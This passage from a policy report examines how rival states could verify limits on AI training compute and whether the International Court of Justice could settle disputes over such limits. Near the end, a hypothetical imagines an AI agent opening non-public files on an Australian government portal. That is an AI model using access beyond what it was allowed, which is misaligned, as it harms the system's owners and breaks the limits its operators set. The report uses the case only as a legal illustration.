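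At this stage B would reveal how many chips it has and where they are. That could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear bases despite the same risk. They consider information about ownership much less sensitive than information about use, which can include the weights and training methods. Inspectors would not need to ask about use if a treaty only capped the number of chips each state could own, but such a treaty would restrict hospitals and scientists as well as developers of dangerous models.

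### Counting the computation

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate how much computing it could have done and ask the owner to account for it. The usual unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 145 days on B's 20,000 chips.

Suppose the meters show that all of the chips were active for the whole period. B declares that they served customers and produces records of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues give a formula for testing such a claim:

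chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of peak speed achieved).

At 40% use, the declared work accounts for only 28 million chip-hours. The missing 42 million would have been enough for 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, exactly one of the two runs that B describes in its legal argument. But companies often run their chips less efficiently when serving customers, so that they can answer quickly. At 16% use, the same declared work accounts for all 69 million chip-hours.

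The result therefore depends on a rate that B knows better than A. Inspectors may accuse an honest company whose chips ran slowly if they assume a high rate, but accepting a low one leaves room for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the best rate that companies can achieve in practice and help slower ones reach it. That would save the owners electricity, but it would also mean giving technical assistance to a rival.

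Inspectors could also use power sensors to estimate how many operations the chips performed. They would multiply the energy the chips consumed by the number of operations the chips normally perform per unit of energy. But that ratio changes with the type of work, the chips' temperature and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Meters for a whole building are easy to install, but they also count the power used for cooling and other equipment. Separate sensors for each chip would be more precise, but a large country would need millions of them.

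Small errors matter when a country has many chips. If B had a million chips and inspectors could explain all but 2% of their work, the unexplained part would equal the work of 20,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in five months. Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computation. They expect this to be true mainly in an agreement's early years.

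### Telling training from other work

During training, the chips repeatedly exchange large amounts of data so that they all work with the same version of the model. When serving customers, they mostly receive questions and send back short answers. The difference shows in the traffic between chips and, less clearly, in how much power they draw. Software could use these patterns to distinguish training from other work, but a government that knew what the inspectors were looking for might be able to disguise its activity. Scher and Thiergart expect such disguises to be difficult to prevent if inspectors rely on power measurements alone.

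They see more promise in limiting the connections themselves. An operator could arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry enough text to serve customers but not the data that large numbers of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables from time to time but would not have to see any code or weights. The operator would lose the freedom to switch its chips back to training, which a company may value highly. The limits must be in place from the start, so they would not help A find out what B's chips did last year.

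Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, could give inspectors more detail. A secure computer could then compare the sample with what the operator declared. The best taps would need access to connections inside or right beside the chips, which would require new hardware designs. If operators encrypted the traffic, they would have to share the keys, which would expose the information that encryption protects unless the analysis took place inside a machine that secrets could not leave.

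Researchers are working on ways to record traffic without seeing its content. Under a forum proposal, *If you can't trust then verify*, the operator keeps the original data on site and gives the inspectors a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Thousands of times a day, the inspectors choose outputs to audit, and the operator must produce the matching inputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips when there is no processor that both sides trust.

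Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes other tools in preparation, including power monitors and a test to confirm that an operator has erased a chip's memory. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in their adoption. It says it needs companies and governments to specify which claims they most want to check, because some tools can verify only one claim.

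### Checking a declared run against its records

If B admitted to a training run and said the run had stayed below the limit, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the training data and code. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether they arrived at the next saved copy. This method, known as proof-of-learning, takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

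Inspectors could probably detect falsified training records by repeating a small fraction of the run. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP is divided into 10,000 segments and the developer falsified 5% of them. If inspectors repeat 60 segments, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Repeating 60 segments takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or around nine days on 2,000 chips. However, this calculation assumes that inspectors will recognize every false segment when they repeat it. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have found ways to fake records for training that never took place, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch these fakes.

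An honestly reported training run may also give slightly different results when it is repeated. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. Some systems fix the order, but graphics processors often run faster without a fixed order. Inspectors and the developer would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept.

B says that its chips did no training, so it has no training run for inspectors to repeat. They could instead repeat some of the customer requests in B's records to check whether the claimed work was real. This would require B to keep those requests, which might contain medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, or storing a random sample. Neither would help A much if it became suspicious months later.

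When a safety test is required, inspectors must also make sure that the model they test is the one the developer uses. A technique called Confidential Computing may help. The developer and the inspectors both send encrypted information to a protected part of a chip, which runs only a program that both have approved. The chip then releases the result with a digital signature. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

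Current chips do not offer enough protection against a determined government. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024, according to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite. Hardware faults usually last for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues' alternative is a separate group of computers that the two sides guard together. Inspectors would supply and operate the computers, and the inspected state would control the room and everything that left it. This requires trust and a lot of spare computing power. Lee and Hedlin question whether any US government body would have enough computing power to test advanced models itself, let alone check another country's.

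### What employees could tell inspectors

Large training runs need many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers may also know that a site exists or notice that it does not match its official description. A government would struggle to keep all of these people quiet, and inspectors can talk to them without waiting for new equipment.

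Baker and colleagues propose that a developer regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so that a longer conversation would not reveal who had reported something. Employees could read the declarations about their own work and say privately whether they were true. An employee could expose a false declaration without knowing about the whole scheme. For example, an engineer in B might know only that her team had used 5,000 chips for training in March, but that would be enough if B had declared that all of them were serving customers.

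Employees could tell inspectors about a forbidden run and where to look for evidence, but they would not hand over weights or code. B could ask staff afterwards what inspectors had asked them, to check that nobody was using the visits to collect trade secrets. But this right would also make it easier for B to pressure witnesses, so the rules would have to forbid B from asking what employees had answered.

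Money can encourage people to report violations. The American securities regulator reported about $600 million in awards to whistleblowers in 2023, and such programmes contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for people who could not safely return home. To discourage false accusations, it could pay only after inspectors had confirmed a report by other means.

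Interviews can also yield information from employees who do not intend to reveal any. Inspectors may notice that two people describe the same month differently, or that someone cannot explain the job he supposedly does. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

A government can weaken all these methods by limiting a secret project to a few loyal people and watching them closely. AI is also taking over more of the work of training AI, so future projects may need fewer engineers. National intelligence agencies can keep looking without B's permission when the official channels fail. But a country that obtained evidence by spying may be unwilling to show it to others, who then have to decide whether to believe the accusation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes whistleblower protection partly so that employees can confirm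 their employer's claims as well as challenge them. This helps an honest government, which needs witnesses whom outsiders will believe.

### How soon inspectors could start

Researchers disagree about whether states could verify limits on AI training today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. It expected that states could immediately verify agreements to pool money or computers for a shared project, but that detailed rules for AI weapons would still be hard to verify after the five years.

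Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near future. They think that states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough access could make up for missing technology, though most of the methods they examined require years of research. These positions are compatible because they allow different amounts of secrecy. If B let inspectors count chips, read records and interview staff, they could start next month. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for military and intelligence work and may still have to prove that this work follows the rules. They also assume that training can spread across many sites and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Their plan therefore depends on special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can analyse sensitive records without disclosing them.

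One possible shortcut is to attach a secure processor to existing AI chips and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that development would take one to two years, and production and installation another year. Few people were working on it when Baker and colleagues wrote. They listed grants of $4.1 million in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for this and related hardware. Even $10 million is little money for equipment that must withstand attack by a major power. It would buy only about 330 H100s at $30,000 each.

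*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and presents them as complementary. Going by the names, inspections and interviews would belong to oversight, repeated training segments to proof, and monitoring devices in data centres to infrastructure. The paper stresses that the methods differ in maturity and that public authorities and companies still need to help test them. This position is more cautious than Scher and Thiergart's, and probably more useful to officials who have to find something both governments will accept.

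Some oversight could build on what governments already do at home. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, technology analyst Poe Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms if a company offers the resulting service to the public. But no outside evaluator has a right to remain inside a Chinese laboratory during training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees. If B had such evaluators, they could check the suspected run with much less risk to B's secrets than foreign inspectors would pose, but A would still have to trust the people B had chosen. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification skills together, which might at least show each side how competent the other's evaluators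 are.

### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

A limit of 10^26 FLOP controls computation, but the parties fear the finished model's capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same result with less computation. If the amount they need fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once required 10^26 FLOP would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A site with 2,000 chips could then train it in just over five months instead of four years, without crossing the threshold. New chips are also faster than old ones, which further increases the number of sites that could train such a model.

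The parties could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to enter more and smaller data centres, and eventually ordinary offices. Baker and colleagues do not think any limit on computation can prevent a particular capability forever. They think verification can give governments time to understand new models and prepare defences before the technology spreads. States could extend that time by restricting chip production or large experiments on more efficient algorithms.

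Research is harder to monitor than training because ideas have no physical form and a good experiment may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might verify limits on AI research. The paper warns that governments could misuse the methods and that its findings might help people evade the limits. Inspectors would also have to look directly at what companies are trying to invent, which is often what the companies most want to hide.

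After pre-training, the main stage of training, developers improve the model with additional examples or with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the better answers. A treaty that counted only pre-training would also miss this work. If it counted all the computation that went into the final weights, B's two linked runs would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and break the notification rule. A and B could therefore settle their legal disagreement in advance by adding a sentence to the treaty that defines which computation counts.

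Measuring the total would still be difficult. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of practice answers, which looks much like serving customers. A developer can also train one model on another's answers, which makes it unclear whose computation should count. And many systems now perform better if they spend longer on a problem before answering. That extra computation doesn't change the weights, so a limit on training cannot cover it. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but accept that a future agreement may have to cover these later stages.

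### Why states might refuse even a useful inspection

These practical problems are part of an older question about arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman begin by asking why rival governments have seldom agreed to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, even though both could save money by doing so.

In their explanation, each rival would gain by secretly arming while the other kept its promise, so neither will agree without some way of watching the other. But what a state shows to prove its compliance may also reveal its weaknesses. Its rival may use that knowledge to attack it or demand concessions, and cannot credibly promise not to. An agreement therefore needs enough access to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection.

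The two sides can agree only if the access needed to catch cheating is no greater than the most a state can safely allow. Otherwise, even an honest government will refuse inspection, however much both sides would save by agreeing. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War arms race between the superpowers, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

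In the dispute between A and B, which of the two levels of access A needs depends on what it is trying to find out. If B admits to both runs and argues only that they should count separately, A needs little more than the total computation in each. Disclosing these totals would probably do B almost no harm. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general relationship between computation, data and a model's abilities, so publishing such figures would not change the balance between them.

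Inspectors would need much more access to settle the argument over facts. Satellite images and electricity records fit both A's suspicion and B's denial. A count of the chips would confirm that B could have done the run. With meter readings, A would still argue about whether the chips had worked at 16% or 40% of their maximum speed. To resolve that, inspectors might have to examine B's software and repeat some of its work, which could show them how B serves its models more cheaply than A does. If the building also handled military intelligence, inspectors might learn when B's forces were busiest and what those forces were studying.

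B might refuse access for any of these reasons, whether or not it had cheated. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as sometimes happens in nuclear inspections. That inference is reasonable when an honest state has little to lose by granting access, but much less convincing when access would reveal the state's best methods or help a rival choose military targets. A would then still have strong suspicions but no proof.

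A also has reasons to want a solution. When asked about a pause in dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might continue. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes his reply to show why verification matters. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said that even the modest incident channel between the US and China may last only if both governments protect sensitive information.

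### Can technology separate checking from disclosure?

Many researchers think that computers can answer A's question without revealing B's secrets. B would put its records into a machine that both sides trusted, and a program that both had read would add up the training computation and report only whether B had crossed 10^26 FLOP. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, A could check more while B exposed less, which might make a previously impossible agreement acceptable to both.

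This is a serious reply, and it works best for weights. The files for a leading model can take up terabytes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A machine limited to sending one kilobyte per second would need about 32 years to leak one terabyte. Training methods are harder to protect in this way, because a valuable idea may fit in a short message. B would therefore want to check what the machine sent as well as how much. AI systems might eventually audit the records and then have their memories wiped, but nobody knows when they will be reliable enough for a dispute between rival powers.

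Even if the machine leaks nothing, it can prove only that the records B supplied stay below the limit, not that B supplied all of them. To establish that, someone still has to find the chips and check the meters, and this ordinary inspection reveals where the sites are and how they are guarded.

Both sides must also trust the hardware. A might fear that B had altered the machine to give a false answer, while B might suspect that A had built it so that it could spy on B or damage B's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs, joint supervision of manufacturing and random inspections in which experts take some devices apart. They regard these safeguards as possible but challenging, especially when the chips come from suppliers that one side does not trust. The equipment must also be running before a dispute begins, because even a perfect machine installed afterwards could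 not supply sealed records of the suspected run if B had kept none.

A short answer may also give too little information to the people who have to act on it. If the machine reported a violation and B blamed a fault in the machine, a court would want to know how the machine reached its result, and other governments would hesitate to impose sanctions without an explanation. The parties could then allow human experts to see more details, as chemical inspectors do under managed access. But B would have to accept in advance that a false alarm might expose some of its secrets.

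Military computing is the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can, which would let inspectors visit a commercial data centre without seeing anything else. This protects B's armed forces as long as their own computers stay outside the agreement, but B could then hide a training run from A by moving it to those computers.

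## Who accepts the optional clause of the International Court of Justice

A and B could use an existing court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), to decide whether B's two linked training runs count as one. Any member of the United Nations can accept its jurisdiction in advance under the optional clause, though fewer than two in five have done so.

A government makes a declaration by depositing a short statement with the UN Secretary-General. It needs nobody's approval, and its declaration can take effect the same day. Unless the government narrows it, the declaration covers disputes about the meaning of a treaty, any other question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach, and the reparation owed for a breach. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) discusses the case Portugal brought against India in 1955, immediately after making its declaration. The judges held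 that a state that has already made a declaration must expect a new member to sue it on the day it joins. Both states' declarations have to cover the dispute when the applicant files its case, but a government that withdraws its declaration after that, even a day later, still has to answer the case.

### The record since 1934

Vermeer and Akande give the figures up to 2019, and Penny gives the count for February 2026.

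| Year | States with a declaration | Parties to the Court's Statute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 42 | 49 | 86% |
| 1955 | 33 | 80 | 41% |
| 1979 | 45 | 155 | 29% |
| 1993 | 56 | 186 | 30% |
| 2009 | 67 | 192 | 35% |
| 2019 | 74 | 193 | 38% |
| February 2026 | 74 | 193 | 38% |

The 1934 figure is for the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. It slightly overstates how widely states accepted that court's compulsory jurisdiction, because the 49 parties do not include states such as the United States that never ratified its founding protocol. Some governments let their declarations lapse as the Second World War approached. After the war no Soviet-bloc state made a declaration, and most former colonies were wary of limiting their new independence. Many of them also lost faith in the ICJ in 1966, when it ruled that Ethiopia and Liberia had no standing to challenge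 South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia.

The end of the Cold War brought in most of the clause's new members from eastern Europe. Lawyers often date the recovery in acceptance to the 1980s, when the Court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States and showed that a small country could beat a superpower there. That judgment cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of states accepting the clause had hardly moved by 1993.

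The totals for 2019 and 2026 are identical, although some of the participating states changed. The United Nations' official list, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, now includes Kenya among the former participants and Iran among the current ones. Iceland's declaration of 26 February 2026 came after Penny's count and would bring the total to 75 if no other state has left since.

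A case needs declarations from both states, so the system covers fewer disputes than these shares might suggest. In 1934 the 42 participants formed 861 pairs of states that could sue each other, or 73% of all possible pairs among the 49 parties. The 74 participants in 2026 form 2,701 of the 18,528 possible pairs, or about 15%, and reservations reduce coverage further.

### Which states accept

Acceptance varies widely between the regional groups that the UN uses for its elections. These are Vermeer and Akande's figures for 2019.

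| UN regional group | States with a declaration | States in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 21 | 29 | 72% |
| Africa | 23 | 54 | 43% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 33 | 39% |
| Eastern Europe | 9 | 23 | 39% |
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 55 | 15% |

The western group includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which have all accepted the clause for decades. Acceptance is even higher in the European Union, where 24 of the 28 members had declarations in 2019, when Britain still belonged. No Arab state in the Asia-Pacific group has ever made a declaration. China's Nationalist government made one in 1946, but the People's Republic announced in 1972 that it did not recognize it.

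Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force. None of the four countries with the largest military budgets in 2019, the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Russia, had one. But six of the top 15 military spenders did (India, Britain, Japan, Germany, Australia and Italy), and that share, 40%, is slightly higher than the share of all countries. Military spending seems to matter only among the very largest spenders, which include the United States and China, the leading AI powers.

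Acceptance also varies with respect for law at home, but not linearly. Vermeer and Akande compared the declarations with the World Justice Project's rule-of-law index, which ranked 125 countries. All of the top 12 had a declaration, as did 15 of the top 20. Acceptance was lowest in the middle of the ranking and higher again at the bottom, where 11 of the last 25 countries had a declaration. Vermeer and Akande suggest that the weakest and most isolated governments may want a court that can protect them from outside pressure, and that appearing there as another state's legal equal may strengthen their standing.

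### Why governments accept or refuse

Imitation could explain why acceptance clusters by region. Poland made its declaration in 1990, and other formerly communist countries followed. A government may find the step less risky once its neighbours have taken it. But these countries were emerging from the same political system at the same time, and might have accepted the clause without each other's example. Individuals also played a part. Poland's foreign minister in 1990, Krzysztof Skubiszewski, was an eminent international lawyer. The wording of declarations is clearer evidence of imitation. Latvia's 2019 declaration closely follows a German reservation on military deployments and a British one on advance notice.

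Some governments accept the clause because they already plan to sue a particular state. Vermeer and Akande name ten that sued soon after making a declaration, among them Cambodia against Thailand, Nauru against Australia and Cameroon against Nigeria. Only Nauru and Serbia have since left, and the other eight are still on the United Nations list. Joining for a selfish reason therefore doesn't seem to prevent a lasting commitment, although ten cases can explain only a small part of the system. More recently, Iran made its first declaration in more than 70 years on 26 June 2023, limited it to disputes about the immunity of states and their property, and sued Canada on that subject the next day.

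A weak state has a reason to prefer judges to negotiation, since a stronger opponent's army and economy count for less in a courtroom. Sweden made this point at the United Nations in 1971. The 16 declarations without any substantive reservation come mostly from smaller countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia, though some of these governments may simply have lacked the lawyers to draft exclusions. But weakness alone does not explain acceptance, since most of the world's weaker states have no declaration. A weak government also has to believe that it can win, and after 1966 many of them regarded the Court as an instrument of the West.

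The political scientists Emilia Powell and Sara Mitchell look instead at legal tradition. They argue that countries with civil law, which is based on comprehensive written codes, are readier to accept the ICJ than countries with common law or Islamic law, partly because the Court's methods are more familiar to them. High acceptance in continental Europe fits this view, as does the lack of declarations from Arab states in Asia. But common-law Britain, India, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have declarations, while civil-law France, Brazil and Turkey do not. A statistical tendency can have such exceptions, but these include many of the countries whose consent would matter most for AI. Legal tradition may have more influence on the terms of acceptance than on whether a government accepts. Several of the most elaborate reservations began in Britain and its former dominions, including one that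 excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that a state that loses in court must either comply or damage its reputation by refusing. Because that damage does not directly benefit the winner, two governments may both be better off without a court, even if each would sometimes like to sue the other.

If applicants become more likely to win, accepting the clause should appeal more to governments that expect to sue and less to those that expect to be sued. The Court's results allow a rough test of this, because applicants have become more successful. By Vermeer and Akande's count, applicants that sued without the other side's agreement won at least part of their case in only 8 of 32 cases during the nearly four decades before Nicaragua's. They won at least part of their case in 17 of the 28 begun since 2000, excluding those still awaiting a judgment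 on the merits. Acceptance did rise, but likely defendants also became more careful, as some had always been. Australia replaced its declaration in 1954 to stop Japan from suing over pearl fishing, and again in 2002, partly to stop Timor-Leste from suing over their maritime boundary. In 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fishing controls in part of the Atlantic, two days before a controversial law on them took effect. When Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas the next year, Spain sued, but the Court had to dismiss the case because of the exclusion.

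Of these explanations, the harm a government expects from losing a case best accounts for when governments narrow their declarations and what they exclude. It explains less well why Germany and Italy accepted the clause in 2008 and 2014, since both had plenty to lose. For them, a reputation for supporting international law may have been worth the risk. In disputes over AI training, governments can already guess which side they would be on. A country without large data centres would more likely be an applicant, whereas the United States and China would expect to be defendants and are therefore unlikely to accept general jurisdiction for the sake of an AI agreement.

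### How France lost to its own reservation

Reciprocity gives governments a reason to keep their reservations short. An example is *Certain Norwegian Loans*, a case France brought against Norway in 1955. French investors held Norwegian bonds from before the First World War and claimed that the borrowers had promised to repay them in gold. Norway had since stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold, and the borrowers offered to repay in paper money worth much less.

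Both countries had made declarations. France's contained a self-judging exception, which excluded any matter that the French government itself regarded as essentially within its national jurisdiction. Norway's had no such exception, so at first sight Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over the case.

Norway argued that the Court could hear only disputes that both countries had accepted. France had not accepted disputes that it considered domestic, so Norway did not have to accept disputes that Norway considered domestic. Norway then declared that payments on its bonds were a matter for Norwegian law. In 1957 the Court agreed by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether Norway owed the bondholders gold. Neither side had challenged the validity of the French exception, so the Court applied it. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought the exception was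 invalid because the Court itself must decide whether it has jurisdiction.

A government that copies the French wording lets every state it sues use the same exclusion to avoid the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019, only five declarations still contained such an exclusion, and the newest dated from 1972.

### Declarations that a government can cancel in time

Of the 74 current declarations, 58 contain at least one substantive reservation. In 2019 the most common reservation, made by 44 states, excluded disputes that the parties had agreed to settle by another method. Thirty-two declarations excluded older disputes, and 25 excluded cases brought by states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for that case or, usually, within the previous year. A state could make all three reservations and still leave most future disputes to the Court. Exclusions for military and security matters restrict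 the Court's jurisdiction more, as do declarations limited to a single subject, such as Egypt's, which covers only the treaty on passage through the Suez Canal.

The terms of withdrawal can matter more than the reservations. By Vermeer and Akande's count, 41 of 73 declarations let the government withdraw as soon as it gave notice, and only 16 clearly required a waiting period. Another 11 had no end date and did not mention withdrawal, so the Court requires reasonable notice for them. A government that can withdraw immediately can avoid any case it sees coming. Its opponent therefore has a reason to file quickly and without warning, even when it might have done better to negotiate first.

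States can no longer sue Canada under the optional clause without warning. Canada's declaration of 28 August 2023, made two months after Iran sued and too late to affect that case, excludes any dispute unless the other state has given six months' written notice that it intends to go to court. Canada also kept its right to withdraw or amend the declaration with immediate effect. A state that notifies Canada on 1 January 2027 could not file before 1 July, but Canada could withdraw on 30 June and leave the Court without jurisdiction. Britain introduced the same combination in 2017 and Latvia in 2019.

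Canadian and British officials have defended the notice period as a chance to settle disputes without litigation. That is reasonable on its own, and it might have helped with Iran, which gave almost no warning. Penny objects that the two rules together let Canada decide which cases go ahead, even though it has nominally accepted compulsory jurisdiction. He adds that negotiations may be less productive if both sides know Canada can avoid a judgment. In his view, a government unwilling to make a real commitment would do better to revoke the declaration.

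His description of the law is convincing, since the Court confirmed in 2016 that a state may reserve the right to withdraw at once. But governments do not always withdraw when they can. Australia knew in advance that Nauru and Portugal were preparing to sue it and chose to leave its declaration unchanged. A government that withdraws days before a case also shows that it expects, or at least fears, that it will lose. The embarrassment could be enough to keep Canada in court over a fishing dispute, but it would be much less likely to restrain a government that believed its military lead in AI was at stake.

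Reciprocity offers limited help here. Three days before Nicaragua sued it in 1984, the United States tried to change its declaration with immediate effect, although it had promised six months' notice of any termination. It argued that it should have the same freedom as Nicaragua, whose declaration could end at any time. The judges ruled that reciprocity applies to the disputes a state accepts, not to how long its acceptance lasts or how it ends. Spain's declaration solves this problem by promising six months' notice of withdrawal, but a shorter period towards any state that has promised less.

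The notice requirement for applicants is probably reciprocal, because it limits which cases a state accepts. If so, Canada would have to give six months' warning to any state it wanted to sue, and could lose the chance to sue if that state withdrew its acceptance of the clause in the meantime. But if the state had promised that a withdrawal would take effect only after six months, Canada could still file in time, even if the state withdrew the day after the warning.

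### Clauses in treaties

Many governments that refuse to make an optional clause declaration still accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in particular treaties. Between 2016 and 2019, states filed 13 cases without first getting the other side's agreement. All 13 relied on treaties, and only one also relied on the optional clause. On average, only about 20% of parties opt out of the Court's jurisdiction when a major treaty allows it, according to earlier research that Vermeer and Akande cite.

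A compromissory clause is easier to accept because a government can read the treaty and estimate what others might sue it over. Russia has never made a declaration, but in the late 1980s the Soviet Union withdrew its reservations to the ICJ clauses in several human rights treaties. Georgia used one of these clauses to sue Russia in 2008, and Ukraine did the same in 2017. A compromissory clause is also harder to escape, because a state that joined without a reservation generally has to leave the whole treaty. If the clause is in a separate protocol, the state can leave the protocol and stay in the main treaty. The United States did this with two protocols, to the treaties on diplomatic and consular relations.

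Vermeer and Akande examined 239 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General since 1945. Around half of those from the 1940s to the 1960s let one party take another to the ICJ in some form, compared with about a fifth from the 1970s and 1980s. The share rose to roughly 40% in the 1990s and 2000s, then fell to 31% in the 2010s. Since the 1970s, however, almost all such treaties have either let parties opt out of the Court's jurisdiction or applied it only to those that opt in. All five such treaties from the 2010s are opt-in, including the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Minamata Convention on mercury.

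Few states accept an optional clause giving the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction over treaty disputes. Of the 34 parties to a 1998 protocol on air pollution from heavy metals, only Austria, Liechtenstein, the Netherlands and Norway (12%) had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, a share Vermeer and Akande describe as typical of environmental treaties. When jurisdiction is the default and parties can opt out, about 80% remain bound. Inertia explains only part of this difference, since negotiators may choose an opt-in clause because they expect most governments to refuse. Still, drafters who want a court should try hard to make its jurisdiction the default.

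Environmental negotiators have some good reasons to prefer regular reports and compliance committees to a court. Pollution often harms many countries slightly rather than one severely, and a judgment may come after the damage is permanent. Governments may also doubt that judges can handle complicated scientific evidence. The same reasons apply to AI training, where the danger may spread across borders and the evidence consists of chip records and computer code.

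Disarmament treaties are even further from compulsory jurisdiction. Vermeer and Akande found that none in their sample provides for it, either at the ICJ or through arbitration, or even lets parties opt in. Many rely on reports and inspections instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, allow treaty bodies to ask the Court for an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorization. Under an AI treaty with a similar provision, such an opinion could clarify whether linked training runs count as a single run, but it would not bind the parties.

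The sample includes only treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, so it leaves out some important security agreements and two 1986 conventions negotiated at the International Atomic Energy Agency after the Chernobyl disaster. One requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents and the other concerns assistance after them. By default, either side of a dispute under these conventions can take it to arbitration or to the ICJ. States have thus accepted compulsory jurisdiction over urgent warnings about a sensitive technology, which is an encouraging precedent for a duty to notify others about dangerous AI training. But a government gives notice of an accident after something has gone wrong, while A wants to know about a training run that B may regard as a military advantage. Negotiators have a better chance of agreeing on a court if they treat AI training as a safety problem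 than if they treat it as arms control.

They would also have to decide what A must do before it sues. Many clauses require negotiations first, and since the 1970s clauses have commonly also required an attempt to organize arbitration, usually with a six-month limit. The Court dismissed Georgia's racial discrimination case against Russia because Georgia had not genuinely tried to negotiate about that subject before suing. It held that protests and accusations do not count as negotiations. Accusing B of cheating would therefore not be enough, and A would have to offer talks about the missing notice and keep a record of B's replies.

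### A hypothetical Australian claim

Suppose Australia wanted to sue the United States because an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. This hypothetical case uses real declarations under the optional clause.

Australia's declaration of March 2002, as listed by the United Nations, excludes three kinds of dispute: those the parties have agreed to settle another way, those about maritime boundaries and the resources of contested waters, and those brought by states that accepted the clause only for that dispute or less than 12 months before filing. None of these exclusions would stop a case about an intrusion into a government computer. But the United States ended its declaration in the 1980s, so Australia could not use the optional clause to bring a case against it, even with strong evidence.

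Australia might instead bring the case under a treaty, but it would need one that covered the intrusion, bound both countries and contained an ICJ clause that the United States had not excluded. The United States now almost always excludes such clauses when it joins a treaty. Some older clauses still bind it, such as the one in the convention on attacks against civil aircraft, but they concern other subjects.

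The result would be different if the agent had belonged to a Japanese company. Japan's declaration does not exclude this kind of dispute, and Australia made its own declaration long enough ago to satisfy Japan's rule against newcomers. Australia could file at once, and Japan could avoid the case only by withdrawing its declaration first. After Australia sued Japan over Antarctic whaling and won in 2014, Japan excluded disputes about marine life but continued to accept compulsory jurisdiction. If the company were British, Australia would again be unable to use the optional clause, because Britain's declaration excludes disputes with other members of the Commonwealth.

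Even against Japan, Australia would have to prove that the Japanese government, not just the company, had broken a duty under international law. It might argue, for example, that the government knew of the danger and failed to act. Against the United States, Australia would first need Washington's consent, which Washington could refuse without giving a reason.

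## National security before courts with compulsory jurisdiction

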